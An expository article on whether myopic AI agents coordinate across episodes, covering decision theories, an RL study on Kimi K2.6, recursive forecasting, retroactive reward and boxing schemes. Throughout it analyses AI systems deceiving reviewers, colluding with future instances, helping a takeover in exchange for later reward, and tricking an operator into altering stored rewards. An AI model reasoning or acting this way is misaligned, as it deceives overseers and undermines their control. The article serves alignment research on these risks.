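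Language models choose partly at random, so two runs with the same weights and prompt can differ. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a research note from 2026, points out that an agent's choice is then evidence about another run only if the agent is unsure of its own tendencies. Suppose the agent considers every rate of refraining in this game, from 0 to 100%, equally likely. It should put the chance that its predecessor refrained at 2/3 if it refrains itself and at 1/3 if it presses. The difference of 1/3 is well above 0.1, so EDT recommends refraining.

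But suppose developers have run the game thousands of times and told the agent that it refrains 80% of the time. Its choice this time then gives it no new evidence about what its predecessor did, so EDT recommends pressing, as CDT does. The same is true if the agent can read its predecessor's choice in a log file.

The argument is also weaker if the agent knows which episode it is in. The first episode has no predecessor, so an agent that knows it is first will press. An agent that knows it is second can work this out, expects to lose 10 whatever it does, and presses too. The same reasoning can repeat through the whole sequence until no agent cooperates. Superrationality works best if the agents don't know their positions but are fairly confident that there was an earlier episode.

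In the ten-report example, suppose the agent can't tell which report it is writing, and softening the reviewer lowers the current report's score by one point. If the agent softens the reviewer every time, the first report scores 6 and each of the others scores 8, for an average of 7.8. If it works honestly every time, the average is 7. A superrational agent would therefore soften the reviewer even if it cared only about the current report's score. A CDT agent with the same goal would work honestly, because softening the reviewer lowers that score by a point whichever report it is writing.

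### Not knowing which episode this is

Uncertainty about its position can also give a myopic agent a reason to refrain without any assumption that other agents choose alike. In another version of the button game in *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing takes 10 from every episode after the thousandth instead of from the next one. Let p be the probability, by the agent's own estimate, that its episode comes after the thousandth. Pressing certainly adds 1, and with probability p it also costs the agent itself 10, so its expected value is

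1 − 10p

When p is above 10%, this is negative and the agent does better to refrain. If the agent knows how many episodes there will be and considers each position equally likely, it refrains when there are at least 1,112 of them.

A CDT agent would refrain here too, because its own press may cause its own loss. Presses in other episodes may add to that loss, but the agent can't change those, and they make both options worse by the same amount. If a press could hurt only other episodes, an agent uncertain about its position would refrain only if it also treated its choice as evidence about the choices made in those episodes, as in the original game.

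*Open Problems with Myopia* adds an example in which two myopic players, Alice and Bob, play a prisoner's dilemma. There is a 50% chance that the game swaps their actions, so that each gets the reward for what the other tried to do.

| What the players try to do | Alice's reward without a swap | Alice's expected reward with a 50% chance of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| Alice cooperates, Bob defects | −1 | 0.5 |
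| Alice defects, Bob cooperates | 2 | 0.5 |
| Both defect | −1 | −1 |

With the possible swap, Alice does better by cooperating whatever Bob does. A chance lower than 50% can also be enough. If the chance is s, defecting against a cooperator earns 2 − 3s, which is less than the 1 point for cooperating when s is above 1/3. Against a defector, any chance of a swap makes cooperating better. The post compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which selfish people choose fair arrangements because they don't know which position they will occupy.

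For a language model, the most important uncertainty may be whether it is in training or deployment. A model that can't tell might act deceptively in both, if it expects to gain more from deception in deployment than it loses in training.

### Counterfactual mugging

In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, the predictor asks for a small payment. On heads, it gives a large prize, but only to someone who would have paid on tails. A person who has already seen tails gains nothing by paying, but anyone choosing before the toss would want to be someone who pays.

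*Open Problems with Myopia* presents this as a game with two buttons. STOP gives the current agent 1 point and ends the environment. DEFERENCE takes 1 point from the current agent and gives 10 to the agent in the previous episode. An agent that cares only about its own episode scores more by pressing STOP. But the previous agent may have decided whether the current one would exist based on which button it expected it to press. If so, an agent disposed to press STOP is less likely to exist. This gives the current agent a reason to press DEFERENCE only if it values existing apart from the points it collects, or expects its own successor to press DEFERENCE too.

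Whether the current agent has reason to press DEFERENCE depends on how the previous agent makes its prediction. If the previous agent simulates its successor, the current agent can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. Pressing DEFERENCE in a simulation could cause the real successor to exist, so even a CDT agent might press it, as long as it cares about that successor and thinks it likely enough that it is being simulated. If the previous agent instead predicts its successor by reasoning about it, without a simulation, the current agent knows that it exists. Pressing DEFERENCE then neither causes the agent's existence nor provides further evidence of it, so CDT and EDT both recommend STOP.

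Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends DEFERENCE even then. It treats a choice as the output of a procedure that may also determine what happens elsewhere, for example in a copy of the agent or in a predictor's model of it. The agent looks for the output that would have the best consequences across all of these places, including in situations it now knows it isn't in, which is why a follower of FDT pays after seeing tails. Ordinary causal graphs leave out this dependence, but Oesterheld notes that one could add a "logical node" for the shared algorithm's output and treat it as a common cause of what both copies do.

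The table shows what each argument requires and what an agent would do under each theory. It assumes that the agent hasn't seen its predecessor's choice and, in the last two rows, that it values existing.

| Case | What the argument requires | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original button game | Choices that tend to match | Presses | Refrains | Refrains |
| Penalty after episode 1,000 | More than a 10% chance of being in a late episode | Refrains | Refrains | Refrains |
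| Swapped actions | More than a 1 in 3 chance of a swap | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Two buttons, with a simulation | A large enough chance of being the simulation | May defer | May defer | Defers |
| Two buttons, no simulation | A prediction that depends on how the agent reasons | Stops | Stops | Defers |

### Which policies a learner can settle on

These theories describe how an agent could choose, but a trained agent's habits come from its training. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied what happens when rewards depend on an agent's policy as well as on the action it takes. For example, if one self-driving car drives cautiously on randomly chosen days, other drivers don't know this and treat it normally. But if a whole fleet is known for its caution, other drivers may start cutting its cars off.

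Their version of Newcomb's problem has a predictor that knows the probability p with which the agent takes only the opaque box, and fills that box with the same probability. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5. Taking one box therefore earns 10p on average, and taking both earns 10p + 5. The policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

This is highest, at 10, for an agent that always takes one box.

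Bell and colleagues considered learners that, like Q-learning, come to choose the action with the highest estimated value. They proved that if such a learner's policy converges, and its estimates become accurate for that policy, then the policy must be "ratifiable". This means that every action the agent still takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy:

π(a | s) > 0 only if q_π(a | s) = max_b q_π(b | s)

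Here q_π(a | s) is the expected return from taking action a in state s while following policy π. Always taking one box isn't ratifiable, because an agent with that policy would earn 15 instead of 10 whenever it took both. Always taking both is the only ratifiable policy, and it earns 5. A learner that converges must therefore settle on the worse policy, because it compares actions under its current policy rather than comparing policies.

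If an agent plays a symmetric game against its own policy, the ratifiable policies are the ones that form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing only its own action. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means defecting. The same reasoning applies to the button game. If the agent presses in a proportion x of episodes, pressing earns 1 − 10x and refraining earns −10x, so only always pressing is ratifiable. That policy earns −9, while always refraining would earn 0.

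The theorem describes which policies a learner can converge to, but some learners never converge. Krueger and colleagues observed Q-learners cooperating with their past selves, which is compatible with the theorem because those learners kept switching between cooperating and defecting. The result also depends on exploration, since an agent that never tries taking both boxes may never discover that it would gain by doing so. For such agents, Bell and colleagues prove only a weaker condition, which a policy of always taking one box satisfies. They left policy-gradient methods to future work.

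The way the overseer assigns scores can also change the outcome. Suppose a Newcomb predictor is right 90% of the time. If the overseer scores the agent on the money it actually receives, the agent's own decision theory determines what it does. But Oesterheld shows that if the overseer sees only the action and scores it by the expected result, the overseer's decision theory determines what the agent does. An overseer who reasons evidentially would score one box at $900,000 and two boxes at $101,000. Even a CDT agent would then take one box, because its action causes the score. Likewise, a CDT agent in the button game would refrain from pressing if the overseer lowered the score for pressing because a press suggested that earlier episodes had pressed too. Oesterheld assumes that the agent already has a model of the world, so his result describes the agent's incentives but doesn't establish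 what it would learn.

### Training Kimi K2.6 against copies of itself

The Kimi study tested a policy-gradient method on a large language model. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on prisoner's dilemmas in which the other player was a copy with the same weights and the same prompt. Kimi's payoffs were:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi cooperates | 1 | −1 |
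| Kimi defects | 2 | 0 |

A player that cooperates gives up 1 point so that its copy gains 2. The 32 prompts presented the game in different settings. In one, two vendors at a fair each decide whether to keep or cut their prices. In another, each copy writes a haiku, and the score depends only on whether it mentions a river. No prompt contained words such as "prisoner" or "defect", but Kimi reliably recognized the game. In half of the prompts, defecting against a cooperator earned 10 points instead of 2.

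At each of 70 training steps, Kimi made 16 attempts at each prompt, about 36,000 attempts in all. Each attempt's score was its average payoff against the other 15 attempts at the same prompt. Training then compared that score with the average score of all 16.

This method of scoring can never favor cooperation. Suppose k of the n attempts in a group cooperate. A defector earns a total of 2k points across its n − 1 opponents. A cooperator earns 1 point from each of the k − 1 other cooperators and loses 1 to each of the n − k defectors, for a total of 2k − n − 1. The defector therefore scores n + 1 points more than the cooperator, whatever k is. In a group of 16, that is about 1.13 points per opponent. If all 16 attempts make the same choice, their scores are equal and training changes nothing.

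As defection spreads through a group of cooperators, the average reward falls from 1 to 0. This can happen even when the algorithm works as designed, because this kind of training improves a policy only against opponents whose behavior it treats as fixed. One commenter took the fall as a sign that the algorithm had failed, but trained Kimi would earn more than the original against the same opponent, even though it earns less against a copy of itself than the original did. Training on the raw scores, without subtracting the group average, would also favor defection on average, with more random variation from step to step.

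Kimi's written reasoning changed along with its choices. In one attempt at the vendor game from the first step, it concluded that its copy would make the same choice it did, so it held its price. In an attempt from the last step, it still noted that the other vendor was an identical copy, but it concluded that both vendors would recognize slashing as the better move in every case, and it slashed its price.

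To test whether this affected Kimi's views outside the games, the researchers asked it 1,000 times to name the correct decision theory. It chose CDT 3.4 times as often after training as before. They also used DTBench, a set of decision theory questions, 130 of which measure a model's attitudes. On 24 of these, Kimi's answer moved from one that fits only EDT to one that fits only CDT, and on 2 it moved the other way. On balance, about 32% of its EDT-only answers changed. Only 3 of the 24 concerned a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, while 7 involved a predictor, as Newcomb's problem does.

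These views varied with the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a twin, Kimi answered yes in none of 20 attempts before training and in 18 of 20 afterward. When they asked whether LessWrong, an online forum whose members mostly favor cooperating, recommends irrational behavior in that game, Kimi never answered yes, before or after training. It seems to have reasoned its way to agreeing with the forum each time.

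Earlier work had found a similar spread from a narrow game to wider attitudes. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs* (2025), Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a language model to maximize its own payoff in repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, and it also became more selfish in other tests, such as deciding how much money to share. This result supports the idea that such training generalizes, but it doesn't show that the training changes a model's decision theory. A completely selfish agent need not follow CDT, and could still cooperate with its copies if it reasoned superrationally.

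Some of Kimi's defections may not reflect CDT either. In the prompts where defecting against a cooperator earns 10, suppose each copy independently cooperates with probability c. Each then earns 9c − 8c² on average, which is highest when c is 9/16, so even an agent that chose the best policy for all its copies would defect nearly half the time.

### What the Kimi result implies for other models

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* claims only that this effect is possible. The researchers chose a very simple setting and a design that made the effect easy to observe. They think companies are very unlikely to train their released models on games so similar to a twin prisoner's dilemma. In more varied training with several agents, the pressure toward causal decision theory could be much weaker and less consistent, although there might be far more such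 training. Companies might also be able to override the effect easily by training directly for the decision theory they want. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

Other leading models currently state a preference for FDT. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the same question 100 times each, and both chose FDT every time. On the benchmark, stronger models have so far favored CDT less, which is surprising if reinforcement learning pushes models toward CDT. One of the benchmark's developers suggested that AI companies aren't yet doing much of the kind of training that would have this effect. Separate attempts at a coding problem, for example, give a model no opportunity to defect against its copies.

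The models' answers may also be weak evidence of how they would act. Another commenter argued that people who ask about a theory as obscure as FDT tend to like it, so a model that recognizes this may just be giving the expected answer. A model could favor FDT in conversation and still act as CDT recommends when its reward depends on its choice. Coordination between episodes depends on behavior, which the benchmark's attitude questions don't measure directly.

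A model that already always cooperates might be hard to change by this method, because there would be no defections to reinforce. The researchers consider a model that picks the policy that would work best if all its copies followed it, and then follows that policy itself. With the payoffs in the table, it would always cooperate. But if defecting against a cooperator earned 4 points, the best shared policy would be to cooperate only 75% of the time. The model would then defect in some attempts, and training would reinforce those defections until it always defected. One possible defense is to give the model an external source of random numbers, so that it can cooperate at the right rate without relying on its own imprecise randomness.

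A tendency toward CDT would prevent superrational coordination but wouldn't make a model safe in every respect. The researchers note that CDT agents may be more prone to "multiagent turf wars", which could disrupt a company's internal security. Mallen notes in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* that CDT also wouldn't stop a model with a slight regard for others from helping them when it gives up little by doing so. In the button game, a CDT agent that values the next episode's reward at just over a tenth of its own will refrain.

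### Selection among whole policies

Training could also favor cooperation. In a comment on *Open Problems with Myopia*, Mallen agrees that policy-gradient training gives reward-seeking agents an incentive to defect in prisoner's dilemmas, but adds that selection among whole policies, as in population-based training, might lead to some collusion. In the button game, always refraining averages 0 and always pressing averages about −9. Developers who compared the two policies on long runs of episodes would keep the model that refrains, even though every update within an episode favors pressing.

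Bell and colleagues cite earlier work with a similar result for learners that assign values to whole policies instead of single actions. These learners typically converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected reward among those they consider, so they would take one box in Newcomb's problem. The two kinds of selection can operate at the same time. One commenter on the Kimi study compared them to evolution, in which defectors can spread within a population while populations with more cooperators outgrow the others. It is unknown which effect would be stronger for language models.

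Developers can also encourage cooperation by giving several copies a shared reward, as Zarov and colleagues did for the agents in *Avalon-M1*. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the copies' combined payoff is 2 if both cooperate, 1 if one does and 0 if neither does. If both copies receive the total, each gains a point by cooperating, whatever the other does, so even a CDT agent would cooperate. The shared reward makes the copies part of one episode. But a model trained this way might learn a more general rule, such as doing what would be best if all its copies did the same, and apply it to copies that don't share its reward.

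Training may have little effect on the arguments from uncertainty. If the agent can't tell early episodes from late ones, pressing the button that penalizes late episodes changes its average reward by 1 − 10p, where p is the proportion of late episodes. Training therefore discourages pressing in the same cases where a well-informed agent would decide against it. Mallen has a similar concern about models that act on the chance that they are in a simulation. He guesses that this reasoning will usually lead to the behavior that training already rewards. If so, training would put little or no pressure on a model to stop reasoning this way. However, he doesn't expect reward-seeking agents to collude if developers train them in multi-agent environments similar enough to the ones where they will work.

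## When a later episode decides an earlier episode's reward

In the ten-report example, the first report affected later ones by changing the reviewer. Later episodes can also affect an earlier episode's reward. Developers may compute that reward from what the model does in a later episode, or someone may change it after the earlier episode has ended. A model that pursues only its current episode's reward then has a reason to take later episodes into account, because its reward depends on them.

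### A chain of forecasts

Developers may want a model to forecast events further in the future than the rewards it cares about. In *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal that Redwood Research published in April 2026, Arun imagines a model called Requiem whose one-month forecasts beat those of the best human forecasters. In August 2032, its developers ask it about the presidential election in November. The reasoning it gives is more polished than in its short-range forecasts, but soon proves wrong, even on points that Requiem should have been able to predict.

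Requiem's developers had always rewarded it soon after it answered. They could check forecasts of up to about a month against events, but a reward model scored longer ones immediately. Requiem therefore learned to make its long-range forecasts look impressive.

Arun's proposal, which draws mostly on Alex Mallen's ideas, replaces the three-month forecast with three one-month forecasts:

| Date | What the model forecasts | What determines its reward |
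|---|---|---|
| August 7 | What it will forecast on September 7 | The September forecast |
| September 7 | What it will forecast on October 7 | The October forecast |
| October 7 | The election result | The result on November 7 |

Each forecast is a separate episode whose reward arrives a month later, which is soon enough for Requiem to care about it.

The argument for honesty starts from the last forecast. The result determines October's reward, so the model does best in October by giving its real estimate of a candidate's chance. In September, it does best by predicting that estimate, and in August by predicting the September forecast. Suppose the developers score each forecast by its squared error, and let Y be 1 if the candidate wins and 0 otherwise. The best forecast at each date is then the average value the model expects for whatever it will be scored against:

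f(Oct) = E[Y], f(Sep) = E[f(Oct)], f(Aug) = E[f(Sep)]

where each average uses what the model knows on that date. The average of a later, better-informed average is just today's average, so the August forecast equals the candidate's chance of winning as it appears in August. Nobody ever has to compare the August forecast with the election.

If the model could foresee in August that it would make a mistake in October, it would also have a reason to avoid that mistake then. This assumes the later model is at least as good at noticing the mistake. Arun proposes that developers explain the whole argument to the model, so that it knows why honest forecasting is its best strategy.

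The method is for models that want reward or something close to it. If Requiem instead wanted to please whoever asked the question, the September comparison would give it no reason to change its answer.

Developers could also train a model on questions about past events that happened after its training text ends. They would then have the answers immediately, even for questions that span several months. However, a reward-seeking model might distinguish these questions from ones about the real future, whose answers nobody can check for months.

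### The likeness to temporal difference learning

Recursive forecasting closely resembles temporal difference learning, a family of reinforcement learning methods that correct each estimate using the next one instead of waiting for the final outcome. The update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the current state s, s′ is the next state, r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount rate and α controls the size of the correction. In the election example, V(s) is the August forecast and V(s′) is the September forecast. r is 0 because there is no intermediate result, and γ is 1 because there is no discounting. The correction is therefore proportional to V(s′) − V(s), the difference between the two forecasts.

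Temporal difference learning is meant to make estimates more accurate over many updates, whereas Arun wants forecasts that the model can already make. He hopes that the promised rewards will work even before any training on them. If the model isn't yet a good forecaster, training on the differences would also improve its forecasts.

The update also changes only the earlier estimate. A method that reduced the squared difference by adjusting both estimates would pull the later one toward the earlier one, even when the later one was right. Forecasters who cared about each other's rewards would likewise have a reason to move later forecasts toward earlier ones.

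### What a chain could gain by underreacting

Suppose a model forecasts a candidate's chance of winning twice. Its first forecast is 0.5. New evidence then moves the true chance to 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability, and the model forecasts again. The first forecast loses points equal to its squared difference from the second, and the second loses points equal to its squared difference from the result.

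If both forecasts are honest, the first always misses the second by 0.3 and loses 0.3² = 0.09. The second loses an average of

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

Suppose instead that the second forecast moves only halfway, to 0.65 or 0.35. The first forecast then misses by 0.15 and loses only 0.0225, while the second loses an average of

0.8 × 0.35² + 0.2 × 0.65² = 0.1825

| Second forecast | Loss on the first | Loss on the second | Total |
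|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Halfway: 0.65 or 0.35 | 0.0225 | 0.1825 | 0.205 |

The chain as a whole gains 0.045 if the second forecaster underreacts to the evidence, and moving exactly halfway gives the lowest possible total penalty. But the second forecaster loses 0.0225 by underreacting. In this setup, if it cares only about its own episode, it will report honestly, giving 0.8 or 0.2.

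Developers could remove this protection by accident. If they added up the losses and gave both forecasts the same reward, the two would form one episode, and training would favor moving halfway. An outer loop that compared whole models by their total loss would also favor moving halfway. Moving gradually reduces the total loss more in longer chains. With nine forecasts after the evidence arrives instead of one, and no further evidence before the result, honest forecasts would still have a total loss of 0.25, but approaching the true chance in small, equal steps would reduce it to 0.169.

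Even slight concern for the earlier forecast causes some distortion. If the second forecaster counts each point lost on the first forecast as w points lost on its own, it does best by moving a fraction 1/(1 + w) of the way from the first forecast to its honest one. At w = 0.1, it would report 0.773 instead of 0.8. It would lose less than 0.001 points, and the first forecast would lose about 0.016 fewer. In the ten-report example, an agent with little enough concern for later reports behaved exactly like one with none. There is no such threshold here, because a very small departure from an honest forecast has almost no effect on the forecaster's own score.

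If these forecasters know the date, superrationality gives them little reason to underreact. The election result determines the last forecaster's reward, so it gains nothing from moving halfway. That removes the reason for the one before it to cooperate, and so on back through the chain, as in the button game when agents know their positions.

Arun suggests that a model might learn to collude with its future instances to make reward easier to get, but is unsure how severe this risk would be in practice. A model that only answers the same forecasting question repeatedly has few ways to shape the world, though it would have more if people acted on its forecasts.

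A selfish forecaster might also try to make the next forecast easier to predict. For example, if both models can use the same memory file, the August model could increase its own reward by leaving a persuasive note in favor of its number. The September model wouldn't have to cooperate knowingly. But if the note misled the September model, that model would tend to lose reward, so training should teach it to distrust such notes.

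### Where the forecasting argument can fail

The last forecast in the chain has to be scored against a real result. Otherwise, the forecasts could converge on any number, as long as they were consistent with one another.

Biases can accumulate along the chain. Suppose the model is biased toward optimism, so that it treats raising a forecast by 0.1 as worth 0.01 points. Under squared error, its best forecast is then 0.05 higher than its expected next forecast. If all three monthly forecasts have this bias and the model accounts for this, the August forecast will be too high by 0.15. In a chain of 13 weekly forecasts, the first could be too high by 0.65. Arun notes that the bias grows linearly with squared error but exponentially with a logarithmic score. A bias that affects only the final answer is added just once, however long the chain is. Training should also reduce biases that accumulate,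 because every forecast 0.05 higher than the next one loses reward.

The model also has to believe that developers will score it as they promised. If it thinks that it is in a test and that nobody will compare its forecasts, it may again write whatever looks good immediately. Developers would need a record of keeping their promises to models. Arun says the method might work almost as well if the model believes that developers reward it only some of the time.

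How people use the forecasts also matters. A public election forecast can affect how people vote, which gives the model an incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions. The forecasts become less reliable if developers train another model to score well on them. For example, if developers rewarded a second model whenever the forecaster predicted that it would pass an audit, the second model could learn to tamper with the measurements the audit relies on.

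Even without such training, a forecaster may learn to predict the measurement rather than what people care about. Suppose developers ask which auditing technique will be most effective, and they judge techniques by how well they catch test models deliberately made misaligned. The forecaster earns reward by recommending the technique that catches those models, even if it would miss real misalignment.

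The most serious failure occurs if the model expects misaligned AIs to take over and control its reward, because it may then give the forecast those AIs would want. Arun therefore recommends the method mainly for events that will resolve well before any takeover. Measuring the outcome just before a takeover wouldn't be enough, because the last forecaster's reward could still arrive, or change, shortly afterward. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen adds that rewarding models for long-term outcomes may make them more responsive to long-term manipulation by others, so such rewards probably shouldn't make up most of a model's incentives.

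### Changing a reward after the episode

Retroactive reward is reward that someone assigns or changes after the episode it applies to has ended. Developers have ordinary reasons to do this. For example, Cold Takes' *Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads* describes a hypothetical model, Alex, that could bribe an employee to change its reward signals. If people discovered the bribe later, they would probably give Alex a large negative reward for it or retrain the model more extensively.

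If developers regrade January's work in June and train on the new grades, the incentivized episode for that work extends to June. A model that expects later audits has a reason not to fool today's reviewer. But it may also accept a low grade today if it expects to control the grading system later and raise the grade itself. Raising the grade tempts only models that want reward or something reward would bring them, so a model that only wants its reports to be accurate has no reason to do it.

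In the ten-report example, softening the reviewer lowers the first report's grade from 7 to 6. Suppose that, with probability p, someone will later raise the grade of a softened report by B points. A model that wants only the highest final grade for this report will soften the reviewer if

pB > 1

If the later episode can only raise the 6 to a 10, p has to exceed 25%. If it can record any number and every extra point counts equally in the model's choices, a raise of 1,000 points would be enough even with a 0.2% chance. A model would be harder to influence this way if additional reward above some level didn't affect its choices.

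The model's response also depends on which reward it wants for the current episode. It may want the highest reward that this episode will ever receive, however long that takes, or only reward that arrives soon. Reward given ten years from now could influence the first kind of model but not the second, even though neither cares about any other episode. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen similarly speculates that models willing to wait for reward might in practice behave like schemers, because they expect future AIs to take over and reward them for their help.

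Training on an old episode also requires a record of it. Mallen suggests that developers might avoid keeping records of runs in which a model monitors other models, so that nobody could reward those runs later. Developers could still correct a monitor's mistakes by rerunning it on the same input. He is unsure how a model would weigh other, more expensive ways of rewarding it later.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

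A model that helps a later episode gain control of the rewards has to trust the model in that episode to reward the earlier one in return. Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, illustrates this difficulty. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and offers to take him to town if he will pay once they arrive. The man has no money with him, and the driver is very good at telling whether people will keep their promises. Once in town, the man is safe whether or not he pays, so if he is selfish, he will keep his money. The driver would foresee this and leave him in the desert, although both would have been better off if the man were someone who would pay.

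Here the earlier episode is in the driver's position, because it gives something up first and can't make the later episode reward it in return. The later episode, which gains control of the reward system, is in the hitchhiker's position. Once it has control, it can give itself the maximum reward and no longer needs the episodes that helped it.

A CDT agent wouldn't pay, since paying can't cause help that has already arrived. Evidential decision theory doesn't clearly favor paying either, because an agent that already knows it received help learns nothing more about that by paying. Functional decision theory recommends paying, for the same reason as in counterfactual mugging. The theoretical argument that reinforcement learning favors CDT is therefore also an argument against this kind of collusion, because a model that knows its help won't be repaid in a later episode has no reason to provide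 it.

Mallen accepts this argument in theory but finds little comfort in it, because repayment would be "extraordinarily cheap" for an agent with full control over the reward system. Such an agent may only have to change some numbers or run a little extra training, whereas the hitchhiker has to hand over money he would like to keep. Mallen discusses collusion between individual actions that each seek their own return, but the same problem arises between episodes.

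Very slight concern for the earlier episodes would then be enough to motivate repayment. Suppose repayment takes resources worth 0.001 points to the later agent and gives an earlier episode 10 points. A CDT agent will repay if it values the earlier episode's points at more than one ten-thousandth of its own. In the button game, where an agent could give up 1 point to save the next episode 10, the threshold was a tenth.

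The later agent might also reward the earlier one for instrumental reasons, for example because it still needs help from others and wants them to expect a reward. Or it might have a habit of making trades in which others gain a lot and it gives up little. The later agent doesn't have to give the reward, but the earlier agent could reasonably expect that it might. This is enough to tempt the earlier agent to help if the possible reward is large compared with what it would give up.

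### The free-rider problem

Even if a later agent is sure to deliver the reward, the agents in earlier episodes may each prefer to let the others do the work of helping it. Suppose every episode will receive the maximum reward after a takeover, whether or not its agent helped. An agent that helps risks being discovered, so each is tempted to hold back and collect the reward anyway.

For illustration, suppose that an attempt to gain control will succeed with probability 0.50 if one more episode helps and 0.45 if it doesn't. Success brings each paid episode 10 points, and the risk of discovery makes helping worth 1 point less to the helper. If the later agent pays everyone, helping raises an episode's expected payment by only

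(0.50 − 0.45) × 10 = 0.5 points

This is less than the 1 point it loses, so a selfish agent doesn't help. If the later agent rewards only those who helped, an earlier agent expects 5 points for helping and none for not helping, so it helps.

The later agent might therefore try to pay each episode according to its contribution. Mallen thinks its judgments could be quite flawed, which would leave some of the free-rider problem in place. In this example, suppose the agent correctly identifies whether an episode helped with probability a. It pays helpers when it is right about them and non-helpers when it is wrong. Helping is better when

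0.50 × 10a − 1 > 0.45 × 10(1 − a)

which is true when a is above about 58%. Judgments only somewhat better than chance would be enough at these prices. They would have to be more accurate if the reward were smaller or discovery more likely.

Larger rewards also weaken the free-rider problem. If success brought 30 points instead of 10, an episode would help even if the agent rewarded every episode, since helping would raise the expected value of that reward by 1.5 points. But if a takeover involved a million small contributions, each would barely change the chance of success, and much larger rewards would be needed. Mallen concludes that collusion is quite plausible but would require the helpers to navigate "complicated multi-agent dynamics".

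### Distant incentives

The reward could also come from something other than an episode of the same model, even something that doesn't exist yet. Mallen discussed this in a February 2026 post, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, and summarizes his argument in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*. He argues that whoever ends up in power, whether humans or AIs, will probably reward past behavior that helped them, at least to some extent, because doing so takes very few resources. A reward-seeking model can anticipate this and begin serving that future power now, without receiving any message from it.

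An instance with an ambitious goal could promise other instances reward for their help, and the promise would be credible if the AIs seemed able to take over. If no one communicates with the model, it has to infer who might gain power, what they would want and whether they would reward it. Mallen thinks this kind of manipulation is plausible but quite uncertain. He expects it to matter most in high-stakes situations, where many parties would want to influence the model's behavior.

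Developers could also reward models later for staying loyal. Suppose a model thinks the developers will remain in control with probability d, and that whoever has control will give R points to models that supported them. The model then expects dR for staying loyal and (1 − d)R for helping the developers' opponents, so it favors whichever side it thinks is more likely to win. If the model expects only the opponents to reward their supporters, it could side with them even when it thinks they will probably lose. If R is 100 and the model immediately loses 1 point for helping them, a chance of success above 1% would be enough.

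The future power could also run many simulations of the model's present situation and reward the simulated copies that help. This possibility is called anthropic capture. It could affect a model that cares only about immediate reward, because the model might be one of the copies and receive its reward at once. Arun points out that training would penalize a forecaster if this reasoning made its answers worse, though the penalty might be too small to remove the reasoning.

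*Secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability* lists what a model would need in order to respond to a distant party. The model would have to understand its situation very well, infer who might control its reward and what they want, weigh a distant reward against an immediate one, and care about reward beyond the current episode. The last condition seems too strict, since a retroactive reward can go to the current episode itself, but the model would at least have to be willing to wait for it.

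The same work argues that training selects against this responsiveness only when acting on it loses immediate reward. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* adds that if training episodes interact, models that seek reward for other episodes may often lose reward in their own episodes, for example by colluding or trying to change the training environment, unless they learn to hold back.

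It is unclear how widely reward-seeking occurs. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the study by Højmark and colleagues with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This is evidence against assuming that such training always produces reward-seekers, though a null result in one model doesn't overturn the original finding.

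Neither experiment tested whether models respond to distant incentives. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list from the team behind the original study, suggests that current models probably want to please their graders for its own sake. It proposes changing a model's beliefs about whether its graders have power over its long-term goals. Researchers could adapt this by teaching one copy of a model that its developers will control all later changes to its reward, and another copy that a rival will. If the second copy favored the rival even when this lowered its immediate grade, it would be responding to a distant incentive.

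Mallen suggests making the developers' continued control look likely and desirable to the model, mainly by giving it most of what it wants as long as it appears to cooperate. He also describes training copies of a model in situations that look identical, each with a reward function designed by different people, and deploying only the copy trained on the developers' rewards. The aim is a model that responds only to its developers' incentives. Developers could also try to convince a model that they are more likely to stay in control than they are, but Mallen expects such false beliefs to have side effects such as worse strategic advice. He would consider misleading a model this way mainly if its job is to monitor other models.

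## Isolating episodes from one another

Measures like these aim to change what a model expects to happen. Developers can also leave those expectations alone and cut the connections through which one episode affects another. No known arrangement cuts every connection, and most arrangements make the system less useful.

### A sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed locking an AI in a room with a human operator. Their agent, BoMAI (for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), prints text on a screen. The operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is closed. The operator can press a button to get out, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. Each episode also has a time limit. An operator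 then comes in and starts the next episode, which locks the door again.

BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize the reward it expects in the rest of the current episode. Its designers write this horizon into the planning formula rather than relying on training to produce it. The agent can affect the outside world only after the operator leaves through the door, and by then it has received all the reward it will get for that episode. Taking over the outside world would therefore gain it nothing. The safety argument depends on the door, while the operator is there to judge work that no program can grade.

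Cohen and colleagues point out a gap in their own argument. The computer stores the rewards in its memory, and the agent might trick the operator into starting an outside process that later alters the stored number, which would change the reward retroactively. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the number the operator enters has always matched the number the computer ends up storing, so the agent can't learn from experience which of the two is its reward.

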